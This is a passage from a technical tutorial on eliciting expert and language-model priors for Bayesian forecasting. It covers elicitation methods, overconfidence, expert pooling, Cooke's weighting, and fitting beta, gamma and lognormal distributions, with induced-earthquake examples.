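In the *quantile* method, the analyst chooses the probabilities and the expert supplies the values. For τ, the conversation might go like this:

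1. What are the lowest and highest plausible values? The expert says 0.2 and 30 days.
2. Which value is τ equally likely to be above or below? The expert says 3 days, which is the median.
3. If you learned that τ was below 3 days, which value would split the remaining possibilities equally? The expert says 1.5 days, the lower quartile.
4. And if you learned that it was above 3 days? The expert says 6 days, the upper quartile.
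5. Would you rather bet that τ is between 1.5 and 6 days, or outside that range? An expert who has a preference should revise the quartiles.

Morgan and colleagues note that quantiles have clear definitions and depend less on the analyst's choices than some alternatives do. However, experts say they find it easier to give the most likely value than values in the tails.

In the *fixed interval* method, the analyst instead names the values and the expert supplies the probabilities, for example the chance that τ is longer than a week. Hahn, in *Re-examining informative prior elicitation through the lens of MCMC*, suggests asking the expert only how much more likely one interval is than another. If an expert considers one interval twice as likely as a second and three times as likely as a third, the three probabilities are about 55%, 27% and 18%. The expert compares every pair of intervals, so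 five intervals require ten comparisons, and the calculation averages out small contradictions.

In the *roulette* method, the analyst divides the range into bins and gives the expert 20 chips, each worth 5% of the probability, to stack in them. Thall, Ursino and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian treatment comparison using parametric mixture priors computed from elicited histograms*, used chips and bins with 17 doctors before a trial in children with a rare kidney disease. The trial could recruit only 70 patients, too few for a firm conclusion from the data alone. For each of two drugs, each doctor built a histogram of their beliefs about the probability that a child would go 24 months without a relapse, and the team fitted a beta distribution to every histogram. Doctors can see the shape of their beliefs as they stack the chips, which helps to explain the method's popularity. However, the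 analyst's choice of bins influences the result, and someone with 20 chips can't express a probability of 1%.

A fourth approach uses *imagined future samples*. Suppose an expert expects two felt earthquakes a year at a site. The analyst asks what yearly rate the expert would predict if the next three years brought 15 earthquakes, or five a year. An expert who would then predict three a year has moved a third of the way towards the imagined data, which implies that they treat their existing knowledge as worth about six years of records. The analyst can therefore measure the strength of the prior without mentioning standard deviations. But psychologists have found that people often revise too little in such exercises, which would make the prior look stronger than the expert's knowledge justifies.

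### Overconfidence, format and order

People tend to give ranges that are too narrow, whatever the method. Alpert and Raiffa (1982), in *A Progress Report on the Training of Probability Assessors*, asked Harvard business students for ranges that should have missed the true value 2% of the time. The ranges missed about 40% of the time, and still missed about 20% of the time after the students saw their results and tried again. In *Overconfidence in Interval Estimates* (2004), Soll and Klayman found that some ranges were only 40% as wide as they should have been.

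Those experiments used general questions, but specialists have the same problem in their own fields. In *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts*, Speirs-Bridge and colleagues (2010) asked 79 epidemiologists, ecologists and other specialists to predict disease rates or the sizes of animal populations. They asked each expert for a realistic lowest value, a realistic highest value, a best guess and a confidence that the range held the true value, rather than for an 80% range. Once rescaled to 80% confidence, the ranges contained the true value 68% of the time. This was much better than in earlier studies, and asking for the expert's confidence seemed to help. If errors roughly follow a normal distribution, ranges with that hit rate need to be about 29% wider to contain the true value 80% of the time.

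Soll and Klayman also got better ranges by asking separately for the low end and the high end. Winman, Hansson and Juslin (2004), in *Subjective Probability Intervals*, found much less overconfidence when people judged the probability of a given range than when they produced a range themselves. This favours asking experts for the probabilities of fixed intervals, though the values the analyst chooses may influence their answers.

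The evidence on the order of questions is less clear. In several experiments, including those in Block and Harper's *Overconfidence in Estimation* (1991), giving a best guess first either made no difference or reduced overconfidence. Many analysts, however, ask for the extremes first, because they fear that a best guess will act as an anchor and pull the ends of the range towards it. Order also matters when software forces each answer to agree with the previous ones. Hahn warns that an early mistake then distorts everything that follows, even if the expert notices and tries to correct it.

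Ambiguous wording can distort estimates badly. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, put questions from a study of ransomware to panels of language models. The briefing for the models included two figures: 30% of victims pay, and those who do pay $550,000. One question was about the amount paid by those who pay, but most of the models started from $165,000, the average over all attacks. Their estimates came much closer to those of the human experts once the question made this explicit. Lorenz and Fritz found the problem by reading the models' reasons, so it is worth recording human experts' reasons too.

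### Combining several experts

One way to combine experts' judgements is to have the experts agree on a consensus. *Exploiting LLMs for Automatic Hypothesis Assessment via a Logit-Based Calibrated Prior* (2025) summarises the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), in which experts receive training, give individual judgements, discuss them and settle on a consensus, to which the analyst fits a distribution. The consensus is what a rational, impartial observer would believe after listening to the discussion, so the experts don't have to change their own minds. Discussion can clear up misunderstandings that an analyst could not detect with any formula, but Morgan and colleagues warn that confident people may dominate it and that some groups never agree.

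The IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") keeps the discussion but does not require agreement. Each expert researches the problem and privately answers the four questions that Speirs-Bridge and colleagues used. The group discusses the differences between the anonymous answers, and everyone then gives a second private estimate. The analyst rescales the ranges to a common confidence level and averages them. To convert a 60% range to an 80% range, the analyst multiplies the distance from the best guess to each end by 80/60. For example, an expert who gives a best guess of 3 days for τ and is 60% sure that it lies between 1 and 8 days has an 80% range of about 0.3 to 9.7 days. Rescaling can push an end past a physical limit, so the analyst has to check for this.

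To combine whole distributions by formula, an analyst can use a *linear pool*, which is a weighted average of the experts' densities, or a *logarithmic pool*, which multiplies them after raising each to the power of its weight:

linear: p(θ) = w₁p₁(θ) + w₂p₂(θ)

logarithmic: p(θ) ∝ p₁(θ)^w₁ × p₂(θ)^w₂

Suppose two experts disagree about the share of injection sites that produce a felt earthquake. Expert A's distribution is Beta(2,8) and expert B's is Beta(8,2).

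| Distribution | Mean | Standard deviation | Probability that the share is 0.4 to 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 0.20 | 0.12 | 7% |
| Expert B | 0.80 | 0.12 | 7% |
| Linear pool, weights of ½ | 0.50 | 0.32 | 7% |
| Logarithmic pool, weights of ½ | 0.50 | 0.15 | 47% |
| Logarithmic pool, weights of 1 | 0.50 | 0.11 | 60% |

The linear pool preserves the disagreement as two peaks. The logarithmic pool peaks in the middle, at values both experts consider unlikely. With weights of 1 it is narrower than either expert's own distribution, because it treats them as two independent sources of evidence. Zou and Liu (2026), in *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, show that this narrowing is correct if the experts' errors are independent and the starting prior is flat. If the experts share a bias, adding more experts narrows the pool around the wrong answer. Experts who have read the same papers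 on the same few sites probably share some errors, so the linear pool is the safer default. Thall and colleagues used a linear pool, keeping the mixture of the doctors' distributions as their prior.

Before pooling such different distributions, however, the analyst should find out why they differ. If A was thinking of disposal wells and B of geothermal projects, the analyst should ask them both a clearer question.

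### Cooke's method and the case for unequal weights

Roger Cooke's *Classical Model* gives more weight to experts who do well on questions with known answers. The experts answer these *seed* questions without knowing the answers, usually by giving their 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, sets out the calculation. The three quantiles create four bins, which should catch 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values. If N is the number of seed questions, sₖ the share of true values in bin k and pₖ the share that should be there, the test statistic is

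T = 2N Σ sₖ log(sₖ/pₖ)

The expert's calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a T at least this large, according to a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The analyst multiplies this score by an information score, which is higher for narrower distributions, to get the expert's weight. Experts whose calibration score falls below a cut-off get a weight of zero.

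Suppose there are 20 seed questions. One expert's bins contain 2, 8, 9 and 1 of the true values, which gives a T of 0.9 and a calibration score of 0.83. A second expert's bins contain 4, 6, 6 and 4. The second expert was overconfident, because the 90% ranges contained the true value only 60% of the time, and gets a calibration score of 0.006. Even if the second expert's information score were twice the first expert's, the first expert would get nearly 99% of the weight.

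It also depends on seed questions that resemble the real one, which are hard to find for a rare disease or an unusual type of well. Critics add that the calibration score is not a *proper scoring rule*, under which experts get their best expected score by reporting exactly what they believe.

Calleo also notes that seed questions may not be independent. If five of them concern wells in the same basin, and all the operators there cut back injection, every expert may miss all five for that one reason. In simulations, the usual score rejected up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts, when it should have rejected 5%. In three real studies, Calleo estimated that 18 to 21 seed questions carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. A moderate allowance for dependence shifted more than 5% of the total weight in 29 to 44% of 45 published studies.

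A fair test of performance weights sets them with some seed questions and scores the result on others. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment*, did this for 33 studies. When they used 80% of the questions to set the weights, performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the studies on a score that combines calibration and information. Information was about twice as high as with equal weights, but calibration was worse, at about 75% of the equal-weight value. Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's Classical Method*, had removed one question at a time and found no clear advantage for performance weights. Cooke replied that this test is biased against performance weights, because removing a question raises the weight of experts who did badly on it, and that same question is then used for scoring.

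Performance weights thus seem to narrow the distributions but worsen calibration somewhat. They are most useful when some of the experts are poor. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026), which used language models as the experts, found that equal averaging was competitive when all the models were strong but fragile once unreliable ones were included. A forecaster who has few good seed questions and worries mainly that the prior will be too narrow should start with equal weights.

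### What clinical trials do in practice

Morgan and colleagues searched for papers that used experts' judgement to set priors for clinical trials. They found 41 published between 1996 and 2024, 14 of them on rare diseases. Experts' judgement matters more in rare diseases because the prior affects the conclusion more when trials are small, but each expert has also seen fewer patients.

The methods were similar for rare and common diseases, and over half of the papers in each group used some version of SHELF. The clearest difference was that 12 of the 14 rare-disease papers reported training, compared with 10 of the other 27. Eight of the rare-disease papers combined their experts' judgements by consensus. Across all 41 papers, Morgan and colleagues count 12 that used consensus and 17 that used pooling, but they cite 13 and 10 respectively, so these totals are uncertain. Most of the papers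 that used pooling weighted experts equally, mainly because it is hard to tell which experts are better.

The last step, turning the experts' answers into a distribution, was often the weakest. Few papers explained how they did it, and only one compared several distributions, although SHELF recommends this. When a distribution fitted the answers badly, researchers often seem to have kept it for mathematical convenience. Few papers justified their choice of experts.

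### Priors from language models

Expert panels are slow and expensive, so researchers have begun asking large language models for priors instead. The simplest task is to translate words into numbers. In *LLM-Prior* (2025), a model returned Beta(1,1) for a coin about which nothing was known, Beta(5,5) when someone was quite confident that the coin was fair, and Beta(18,2) for a strong belief that it favoured heads. These priors have sensible shapes, but their strengths are debatable. Beta(5,5) leaves a 10% chance that the coin lands heads less than a quarter or more than three quarters of the time, and most people who say they are quite confident that a coin is fair would put that chance lower.

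Models can come close to human experts on questions similar to familiar ones. Lorenz and Fritz gave five copies of a model different expert roles and had them revise their estimates after seeing a summary of the group's answers. When estimating the chance that attackers with AI help would succeed in developing malware, the GPT-5.1 panel differed from a human panel by 5 percentage points on average, while two human panels differed from each other by 16.6. The models did worse on long-range questions. Their median estimate of sea level rise from melting ice sheets by 2050 under strong warming was about 65 millimetres, roughly half that of the human experts. *Had enough of experts?* (2024) compared models' priors for effect sizes in psychology and found that they depended heavily on the model. Most models predicted small effects of 0.2 to 0.25 standard deviations, but GPT-4 predicted about 0.5.

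Language models are at least as overconfident as people. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models 400 questions about health, personality and jobs, with true answers calculated from survey data. The models' 95% ranges contained the true value only 9 to 44% of the time. Larger models did better (43% for Claude Opus 4.5, against 10% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5), but more reasoning did not consistently help. Stronger models have appeared since, so these rates may be out of date. Hobor and colleagues largely corrected the overconfidence by measuring how far the estimates were from the truth, relative to the width of the ranges, on 30% of the questions and widening the ranges on the rest to match, but a forecaster with six past cases has too few to do this well.

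Whether such priors improve predictions depends on the problem and on what they are compared with. *AutoElicit* (2024) compared its priors mainly with an uninformative one, which is easy to beat when data are few. *How many patients could we save with LLM priors?* (2025) used a harder comparison, priors from a meta-analysis of earlier evidence on side effects in clinical trials. The language-model priors did at least as well with 80% of the patient data as the meta-analytic priors did with all of it. Zou and Liu compared a model's priors for regression coefficients with the best standard alternatives. Over 18 outside problems, the model's best guesses clearly helped in six and hurt in four. Letting the data determine how much to trust those guesses cut the harm from a wrong one to a quarter of what it had been.

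Asking the same model repeatedly adds very little. *AutoElicit* combines the answers to 100 rewordings of a question, but Zou and Liu found that the average of 20 answers was no more accurate than a single one. The errors were correlated at 0.92 to 0.99 across repeated answers, rewordings and even two companies' models. A logarithmic pool of such answers would be badly overconfident, so it is better to count them all as one expert.

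A few words from a human specialist may help more than a language model's prior alone. *HapBO* (2026) used priors to guide the search for good settings in a specialised laboratory task. A prior from the language model alone did not speed up the search. When a person added one informative sentence, the search needed less than half as many trials to reach about the same performance. For an injection project, a model could help to draft questions or turn a seismologist's remarks into a first distribution, which the seismologist would then check. But the model's training data probably includes accounts of Basel, so a correct prediction of what happened there would be weak evidence of its skill.

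## Turning expert answers into beta and gamma distributions

Two answers from an expert are usually enough to determine a gamma distribution, or a beta distribution whose limits the analyst has already chosen. The calculation depends on whether the expert gave an average and a spread, a range, or a best guess and a worst case.

### A beta distribution from a mean and a spread

Suppose an expert's answers imply that a proportion has mean m and standard deviation s. Rearranging the formulas for the mean and variance of a beta distribution gives

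a + b = m(1 − m)/s² − 1

a = m(a + b)

b = (1 − m)(a + b)

*bayprior* (Penn, 2026), which describes a software package for clinical trials, gives the example of a response rate with a mean of 0.35 and a standard deviation of 0.10. Here m(1 − m)/s² is 0.2275/0.01, or 22.75, so a + b is 21.75 and the prior is Beta(7.61, 14.14). The analyst should show the expert the prior's 95% interval, which is 0.169 to 0.557.

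Some pairs of answers are impossible because the variance of a proportion must be smaller than m(1 − m). Otherwise, a + b comes out negative. *Generates Prior Distributions for Proportions* (Pateras and Kostoulas, 2023), the manual for another package, includes an example with a mean of 0.90 and a variance of 0.1, which is above the limit of 0.09. The package lowers an impossible variance until it fits, so a user who enters a standard deviation instead of a variance may get a prior that doesn't reflect what the expert believes.

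The expert can also say how many observations their knowledge is worth. If the mean is m and the knowledge is worth n observations, then a = mn and b = (1 − m)n. A response rate of 0.35 worth 20 patients gives Beta(7,13), which has a standard deviation of 0.104. This is one of four methods that Winkler listed in 1967, according to *Facilitated Prior Elicitation with the Wolfram CDF* by Kahle, Stamey and colleagues.

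Another of Winkler's methods is the imagined future sample. If an expert who expects a share m imagines n new cases with a share s and then changes the estimate to m′, the prior is worth

a + b = n(s − m′)/(m′ − m)

observations. An expert who expects a response rate of 0.35, imagines 12 responses among 20 new patients and moves to 0.47 has a prior worth about 22 patients.

### A beta distribution from two quantiles

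Experts more often give a range. Bélisle (2017), in *Computing Beta distribution parameters*, works through an example in which a proportion has a 95% chance of lying between 0.6 and 0.9, with a 2.5% chance of falling on each side. No simple formula gives a and b from these numbers, so a computer has to search for them.

The simplest search adjusts one quantity at a time. It fixes a + b and moves the mean until 97.5% of the probability lies below 0.9. If more than 2.5% then lies below 0.6, the curve is too wide, so the search increases a + b and adjusts the mean again. For any two quantiles between 0 and 1, there is a beta distribution that matches both, so the search will find an answer.

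Bélisle's program is faster. It starts by treating the range as that of a normal distribution with a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.3/3.92, or 0.077. The formulas above convert these to Beta(23.3, 7.8). The program then changes both hyperparameters together, using the slopes of the two probabilities to set the step size. After five rounds it reaches Beta(22.04, 6.67), which has exactly 2.5% of its probability on each side of the range. The mean is 0.768, slightly above the middle of the range, because the distribution has a longer tail on the left.

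### A beta distribution from a mode and a percentile

Kahle and colleagues describe a method in which the expert gives a best guess and the largest value the proportion could reasonably take. The analyst treats the best guess as the mode m, the peak of the curve, and the largest value as the 95th percentile. If a and b are both above 1, the mode is (a − 1)/(a + b − 2), so

a = [1 + m(b − 2)]/(1 − m)

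Only b is now unknown, and the computer tries values of b until the percentile matches the expert's. In one Ausvet example, a mode of 0.75 and a 95th percentile of 0.9 give Beta(7.39, 3.13). Another example uses the 5th percentile, because the worst case is a low value when the proportion is high. There, a mode of 0.9 and a 5th percentile of 0.75 give Beta(22.99, 3.44).

The method can fail in ways that specifying two quantiles can't. Kahle and colleagues found that no beta distribution has a mode of 0.80 and a 90% chance of lying below 0.92. Every beta with that mode puts more than 90% of its probability below 0.92. In other cases, more than one distribution fits. Two different betas have a mode of 0.35 and a 31% chance of lying below 0.30. One is close to Beta(1.1, 1.2), which is almost flat, and the other is close to Beta(4.6, 7.6). A program that stops at the first solution may return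 either, so the analyst should plot the result.

The prior also depends on what the expert meant by "best guess". If the 0.9 in Ausvet's example were the mean, the prior would be about Beta(13.1, 1.5), worth 14 or 15 observations instead of 26.

### Stretching a beta distribution between physical limits

For a quantity between lower limit l and upper limit u, the analyst converts each answer x to (x − l)/(u − l), divides any standard deviation by u − l, and uses the same methods. Suppose an expert's answers about the activation feedback a_fb imply a mean of −1.5 and a standard deviation of 1, and the limits are −5 and 1. The converted mean is 3.5/6, or 0.583, and the converted standard deviation is 1/6, or 0.167. The result is Beta(4.52, 3.23), stretched to run from −5 to 1.

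The same two answers give very different hyperparameters if the limits change:

| Limits for a_fb | Beta distribution | Probability below −4 | Probability above 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 to 0.2 | Beta(0.73, 0.82) | 0 | 7.7% |
| −5 to 1 | Beta(4.52, 3.23) | 0.5% | 6.1% |
| −10 to 2 | Beta(20.4, 8.4) | 1.1% | 5.6% |

The sum a + b rises from 1.6 to 28.7 although the expert is no more certain, so it can't serve as an effective sample size for a stretched beta. The two wider pairs of limits give similar forecasts for a strong response, which supports the advice to set wide limits. The narrowest pair gives a prior that peaks at both limits.

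### A gamma distribution from a mean or from quantiles

A gamma distribution with mean m and standard deviation s has shape m²/s² and rate m/s². If an expert expects a relaxation time τ of 4 days, give or take 3, the prior has a shape of 1.78 and a rate of 0.44 per day.

Quantiles take slightly more work. Cook (2010), in *Determining distribution parameters from quantiles*, shows how to find one hyperparameter at a time. Changing the rate of a gamma distribution stretches or shrinks the whole curve, which multiplies every quantile by the same factor. The ratio of two quantiles therefore depends only on the shape:

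| Shape | 95th percentile divided by median |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8.4 |
| 1 | 4.3 |
| 2 | 2.8 |
| 5 | 2.0 |

Suppose an expert gives a median of 3 days for τ and a 95th percentile of 13 days. Their ratio is 4.33, so the shape is very close to 1. A gamma distribution with a shape of 1 and a rate of 1 has a median of 0.693, so a median of 3 days requires a rate of 0.693/3, or 0.23 per day.

Cook proved that a solution always exists, because the ratio falls from infinity towards 1 as the shape grows. He showed that the ratio keeps falling at very small and very large shapes but did not complete the proof for shapes in between. He worked out the exact method only after noticing that his earlier software, which looked for the best approximate fit, always matched both quantiles perfectly.

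### Rate or scale

Cook writes the gamma distribution with a shape and a scale, where the scale is one divided by the rate. SAS's *Fit a distribution from quantiles* (2018) uses the same form. It fits a gamma distribution to a median of 4 and a 90th percentile of 8, which gives a shape of about 2.96 and a scale of 1.52 (a rate of 0.66).

Confusing the rate with the scale multiplies the mean by the square of the rate. In the τ example, if the analyst passes the rate of 0.23 to a program that expects a scale, the mean falls from 4.3 days to 0.23 days, or five and a half hours. At Basel, where the final rate was 178 earthquakes a day, the forecast for the period after pumping stops would fall from about 770 earthquakes to about 40.

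Bélisle (2012), in *Computing Gamma distribution parameters*, avoids confusion between the rate and the scale by printing both. For a quantity with a 95% chance of lying between 3.2 and 9.4, the program returns a shape of 13.72, a rate of 2.33 and a scale of 0.43. The analyst can check any program by comparing the mean of the fitted distribution with the expert's answers. Here the mean is 13.72/2.33, or 5.9, which is inside the expert's range. Treating the rate as a scale would give 13.72 × 2.33, or 32, which is far outside it.

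### How errors in the answers affect the prior

Experts round their answers, and might give slightly different ones on another day. *Elicitation of a beta prior for bayesian inference in clinical trials* (2008) notes that medical investigators can rarely give precise answers, and uses simulations to study how this imprecision affects several ways of setting a beta prior. *A Comparison of Two Elicitation Methods for a Prior Distribution* simulates errors in the answers and finds that a method based on modes is more sensitive to them than one based on imagined results. That favours asking experts how they would react to imagined results, but the ranking may depend on the kind of errors simulated.

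An analyst can do a similar test by changing each answer a little and recalculating. In Penn's example, moving the mean from 0.35 to 0.37 raises the strength of the prior only from 21.8 to 22.3 observations. Errors in the standard deviation matter much more. A value of 0.08 makes the prior worth 35 observations, and 0.12 makes it worth 15.

The imagined-sample method is also sensitive to small changes in the expert's answer. The expert who moved from 0.35 to 0.47 had a prior worth 22 patients. If they had said 0.45, it would have been worth 30, and at 0.49, about 16. If the expert states the number of observations directly, a 20% error in that number changes the prior's strength by only 20%, but people may have little idea how many observations their experience is worth.

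When experts give quantiles, the main danger is overconfidence. If an expert's "95% range" of 0.6 to 0.9 really has only an 80% chance of containing the proportion, the prior should be worth about 12 observations, but treating the range as a 95% range makes it worth 29.

Errors in a gamma distribution can appear where the expert said nothing. In this table, the median of τ stays at 3 days and only the 95th percentile changes:

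| 95th percentile | Shape | Rate per day | Chance that τ is below 0.1 days | Chance that τ is above 20 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 1.48 | 0.39 | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| 13 days | 1.00 | 0.23 | 2.3% | 1.0% |
| 16 days | 0.77 | 0.16 | 4.4% | 2.5% |

Raising the upper answer from 10 to 16 days makes very long tails about 18 times as likely. It also makes very short ones seven times as likely, because a gamma distribution with a fixed median can only widen in both directions. An expert who only wanted to allow for a longer tail might well object.

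### Three or more answers

A beta or gamma distribution can match two of the expert's quantiles exactly and still describe the expert's beliefs badly. A third quantile provides a check, but usually no distribution in the family matches all three, so the analyst looks for the one that comes closest to all three.

The software for SHELF, the elicitation framework described earlier, chooses the hyperparameters that minimise

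Σ wᵢ [F(xᵢ) − pᵢ]²

where pᵢ is the probability the expert gave for the quantity lying below xᵢ, F(xᵢ) is the fitted probability, and wᵢ is an optional weight. In one example, two experts agree on quartiles of 25, 30 and 40 for the percentage of voters who will choose a candidate. The software fits several families:

| Distribution | Below 25 | Below 30 | Below 40 | 5th percentile | 95th percentile |
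|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' answers | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.750 | – | – |
| Normal | 0.288 | 0.451 | 0.772 | 12.5 | 50.4 |
| Beta, from 0 to 100 | 0.283 | 0.456 | 0.770 | 15.2 | 51.2 |
| Gamma | 0.279 | 0.461 | 0.769 | 16.2 | 53.2 |
| Lognormal | 0.274 | 0.466 | 0.767 | 17.3 | 55.3 |
| Log Student-t | 0.275 | 0.469 | 0.768 | 14.8 | 64.1 |

All five distributions fit about equally well in the middle, each missing the median by 3 to 5 percentage points, but their 95th percentiles differ by up to 14 points. The analyst therefore can't use the quartiles to choose a family if the decision depends on the tails. It is better to show the experts the fitted 5th and 95th percentiles and ask which they find believable.

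The software also reports which family has the smallest error, but that is a poor guide when there are few judgements. RDocumentation's *fitdist* notes that with only three judgements, the skew-normal is likely to fit best because it has three parameters.

The fitted distribution also depends on how error is measured. SHELF compares probabilities, so fitting 0.99 where the expert said 0.95 counts as a small error, even though it makes extreme values five times too rare. In *Characterising Uncertainty in Expert Assessments*, O'Leary, Low-Choy and colleagues (2015) instead compare the fitted values with the expert's values, using a logarithmic scale for skewed counts. An analyst who mainly cares about extremes should do the same, or give the outer answers more weight.

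If no compromise comes close, the experts may have made a mistake, or they may have two scenarios in mind, such as a well that hits a fault and one that doesn't. In the second case, the analyst can ask about each scenario separately and combine the two distributions, weighting each by how likely its scenario is.

### Limits that exclude the truth

If the true value lies outside a beta prior's limits, the posterior can't reach it and concentrates near the closest limit. As more data arrive, the posterior narrows, so the forecast looks more certain but is still wrong.

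Before the Basel injection, an analyst who knew only about KTB and Paradox Valley might have thought an upper limit of −1 on a_fb was safe, since the highest value at those sites was −1.35. The value at Basel was 0.10. With Basel's b and injected volume, an a_fb of −1 implies about 63 earthquakes of magnitude 0.8 or more during the injection, whereas the fitted values imply 800. A forecast with that limit could have reached 800 only if the update distorted b to make up the difference.

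Analysts now have better guidance from experience since then, but they still have to leave a margin. Mignan and colleagues cite earlier studies of geothermal and other hard-rock sites in which a_fb ranged from −4.2 to 0.4, which extends beyond the range in their own six experiments at both ends.

Even an expert's stated minimum and maximum need care. O'Leary and colleagues asked taxonomists how many species live on coral reefs and found that these extremes could be overly cautious, so they calculated new limits from the best guess, the realistic range and the extremes. One expert gave a minimum of 200 species, a realistic range of 300 to 450, a best guess of 300 and a maximum of 600. The formula sets the limits at 250 and 600, which rules out values from 200 to 250 that the expert considered possible. This may be acceptable for describing an opinion, but it is risky for a prior that will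 later be updated with data.

### Peaks in unexpected places

When a and b are both below 1, a beta distribution is U-shaped, with its highest density at the two limits. If an expert who is very unsure about a proportion gives a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.35, the matching prior is Beta(0.52, 0.52), which puts 27% of its probability within 0.05 of 0 or 1. That could be right if nearly all sites respond or nearly none do, but an expert who doesn't know probably means something closer to a flat prior, whose standard deviation is 0.29.

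Narrow limits have the same effect. For example, a_fb has limits of −3 and 0.2, which are close together for a standard deviation of 1. The formula therefore gives a prior in which values close to −3 and 0.2 are the most likely, although the expert expected a value near −1.5. Wider limits solve the problem.

A gamma distribution with a shape below 1 has its highest density at zero. This happens whenever the standard deviation is larger than the mean, which is common for rare events. Suppose an expert expects 0.02 damaging earthquakes a year at a site but is very unsure, with a standard deviation of 0.06. The shape is 0.11 and the rate is 5.6 years. Although the mean is one event in 50 years, the distribution gives a 50% chance that the true rate is below one event in about 4,600 years. Ten quiet years would reduce the expected rate from 0.02 to 0.007. The expert probably did not mean to treat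 such a short record as strong evidence of safety.

### When to use another family

A *lognormal* distribution, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a normal distribution, often suits rare-event rates better. With the same mean of 0.02 and standard deviation of 0.06, its median is one event in 158 years, and its density approaches zero as the rate does. However, the analyst has to update it numerically, whereas updating a gamma prior on an event rate needs only addition.

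For τ, a gamma prior doesn't make the update any easier, because it isn't conjugate to the formula for the decaying earthquake rate. The analyst can therefore choose the family that best matches the expert. A lognormal is natural when experts think in multiples. An expert who says that τ has a median of 3 days and quartiles of 1.5 and 6 days is describing uncertainty by a factor of two either way. Cook gives the formulas for fitting a lognormal to two quantiles x₁ and x₂:

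σ = (ln x₂ − ln x₁)/(z₂ − z₁)

μ = ln x₁ − σz₁

where z₁ and z₂ are the corresponding quantiles of a standard normal distribution, −0.674 and 0.674 for quartiles. Here σ is 1.03 and μ is ln 3, so the lognormal matches all three answers exactly.

A gamma distribution that matches the two outer quartiles has a median of 3.2 days, close enough that the expert might accept it. But its 95th percentile is 12 days, compared with 16 for the lognormal, and the chance of a τ longer than 30 days is 0.04% with the gamma and 1.3% with the lognormal. Since many of the earthquakes may come after pumping stops, an analyst should ask the expert about that tail before choosing between the two distributions.

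Evidence from other fields is limited, but it shows that no family always fits best. For the expert whose best guess was 300 species, O'Leary and colleagues compared a stretched beta with a lognormal. The beta almost exactly reproduced the best guess of 300 and the realistic range of 300 to 450, while the lognormal gave a best guess of 335 and a range of 273 to 441. However, the beta had an advantage because its limits used extra answers from the same expert. In simulations with a realistic range of 100 to 200, the lognormal was accurate when the best guess was about 130 but poor when it was closer to 100. The choice of family also affected the final result. For one large class of crustaceans, the 95% range for the total number of species was 11,564 to 39,384 with stretched betas, and about a fifth narrower with normal and lognormal distributions.

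A beta distribution is a sensible default for proportions and for quantities whose limits follow from physics or a definition. The parameter a_fb has no physical lower limit, so a normal distribution is a reasonable alternative. Because a_fb is a logarithm, a normal distribution for it is the same as a lognormal for the number of earthquakes per cubic metre.

Even a distribution without limits can make surprises almost impossible. A normal distribution with a mean of −1.5 and a standard deviation of 1 gives almost no chance of a value as low as the fracking value of −9.25. A Student-t distribution with three degrees of freedom and the same mean and standard deviation gives about a 1 in 2,000 chance of a value that low. If experts think a site might be unlike any they have seen, a heavy-tailed distribution represents their beliefs better than a beta with very wide limits.

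## Fitting hyperparameters to a handful of past cases

Past cases can supply the same two hyperparameters as an expert's answers. The quickest method is to choose a prior with the same average and spread as the past estimates. A more careful method is to choose the hyperparameters that make the past data most probable. The most careful is to treat the hyperparameters as uncertain and give them their own prior. With 70 past cases, the last two methods give nearly the same result, but with six, the choice of method can change the forecast substantially.

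### Matching the mean and spread

The first method is *moment matching*. The analyst calculates the mean m and standard deviation s of the past estimates, then puts them into the formulas used for an expert's mean and spread.

The injection table lists eight values of the relaxation time τ, one of which Mignan and colleagues marked as unreliable. The other seven are 0.22, 0.28, 1.12, 3.16, 3.55, 12.59 and 14.13 days. Their mean is 5.01 days and their standard deviation is 5.87 days. A gamma distribution with that mean and standard deviation has a shape of 0.73 and a rate of 0.15 per day.

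With so few values, even the definition of the standard deviation affects the fitted shape. The figure of 5.87 comes from dividing the sum of squared deviations by six, one less than the number of values. Some programs divide by seven, which raises the shape to 0.85.

### Maximum likelihood on the estimates

The second method chooses the gamma distribution under which the seven values would be most probable. The rate is again the shape divided by the mean, and the shape a solves

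ln a − ψ(a) = ln(mean of τ) − mean of ln τ

where ψ is the digamma function, the slope of the logarithm of Γ. The right-hand side is 0.907 for the seven values, so a is 0.67 and the rate is 0.13.

The two fits look similar, but they react differently when one value comes or goes:

| Values of τ | Method | Shape | Rate per day | Chance that τ is below 0.1 days | Chance that τ is above 20 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
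| Seven usable values | Moments | 0.73 | 0.15 | 5.0% | 3.0% |
| Seven usable values | Maximum likelihood | 0.67 | 0.13 | 6.1% | 3.4% |
| Without Paradox Valley | Moments | 0.55 | 0.16 | 11% | 1.4% |
| Without Paradox Valley | Maximum likelihood | 0.70 | 0.20 | 7.2% | 0.9% |
| With the doubtful KTB value | Moments | 0.59 | 0.13 | 8.8% | 2.7% |
| With the doubtful KTB value | Maximum likelihood | 0.49 | 0.11 | 12% | 3.3% |

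Leaving out Paradox Valley, which has the longest τ, doubles the probability of a very short τ under the moment fit. The mean falls by 30% but the standard deviation by only 20%, so the shape falls, and a gamma distribution with a smaller shape has more of its probability near zero. The maximum likelihood shape hardly changes, because it depends on the logarithms of the τ values, and Paradox Valley's 14.13 days is not extreme on a logarithmic scale. The doubtful KTB value of 0.03 days is extreme on that scale, and including it lowers the maximum likelihood shape from 0.67 to 0.49.

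An analyst should therefore check the largest values before matching moments and the smallest before using maximum likelihood.

Neither method estimates the shape precisely. A 95% interval for the shape, based on the likelihood of the seven values, runs from about 0.25 to 1.5. The most probable values of τ are close to zero at the lower end of that interval, while at the upper end the density peaks at about 2 days.

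### Estimation error that looks like variation

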